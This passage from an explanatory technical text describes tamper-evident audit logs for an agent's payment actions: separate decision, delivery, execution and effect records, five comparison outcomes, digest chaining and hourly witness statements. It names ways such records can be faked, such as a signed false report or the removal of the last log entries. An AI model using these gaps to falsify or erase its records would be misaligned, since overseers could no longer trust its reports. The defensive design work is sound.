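| Executor | `payments-gateway` | Whether the right gateway paid |
| Versions at approval and at the claim | 3, 12 and 57 both times | Whether the decision was still current |
| Approval, claim and expiry times | 10:00, 10:03, 10:15 | Whether the gateway acted in time |
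| Claim and result | One claim, "done" | Whether the approval paid only once |
| Payment key and bank reference | `pay-R-88` and the bank's number | Which line of the statement belongs to it |
| Entry number and previous entry's digest | 418 and its predecessor's digest | Whether somebody removed or changed an entry |

The log also needs to record every refused attempt and why it was refused. Otherwise the tester has nothing to inspect after most of the acceptance tests.

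The two digests are useful only if the gateway computes them separately. If the gateway copies h1 from the approval into the payment record, the digests will match even when the bank received a different amount. The gateway should compute the second digest from the message it sent, after translating that message back into the action's fields.

A single log entry that says "payment approved and completed" combines several claims that may not all be true. Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, proposes four separate records: the decision, the delivery of the instruction, the execution, and the effect that somebody observed afterwards. A program then compares them and gives each comparison one of five results:

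- **Satisfied:** the records agree.
- **Failure:** they contradict each other, or one of them reports a failure.
- **Missing:** a necessary record is absent.
- **Not evaluated:** an earlier problem prevents the comparison.
- **Indeterminate:** the records don't settle the question.

If the bank's reply about invoice 2093 gets lost, the log contains a decision and an instruction but no execution record. The correct result is then "missing". If the log allowed only "success" and "failure", the recorded result would be a guess.

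Whoever holds the gateway's key can sign a false report, so a valid signature doesn't prove that these records are true. The effect record is more convincing when it comes from a source other than the gateway. For example, a statement that an accounts clerk downloads directly from the bank is better evidence of a payment than the gateway's own record of it.

Abak tried the format on eleven invented scenarios, including an outdated approval, a changed action and two simultaneous attempts to use one approval. An outside developer wrote a program to check the records, and its results matched the expected ones in 17 of 18 cases. According to the project, the expected answer was wrong in the remaining case. The protocol is still experimental, and the tests don't measure how it performs in a real company.

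Storage is unlikely to be a problem. In Rhodes and Kang's prototype, a typical execution with eight log entries compressed to about 1.1 kilobytes, so 10,000 executions a day would take up about 330 megabytes a month. Keeping everything the agent read could multiply this by 10 to 100.

Chaining the entries by their digests reveals a deletion in the middle of the log, but not at the end. If somebody deletes the last ten entries, the remaining ones still form a valid chain. Abak's remedy is an independent witness who signs a statement with the latest entry's number and digest, the length of the log and the time. If the company's auditor receives such a statement every hour, the auditor can detect the removal of any entry that an earlier statement covers. Entries written since the last statement remain unprotected, so a company could ask for a new statement immediately after each large payment.
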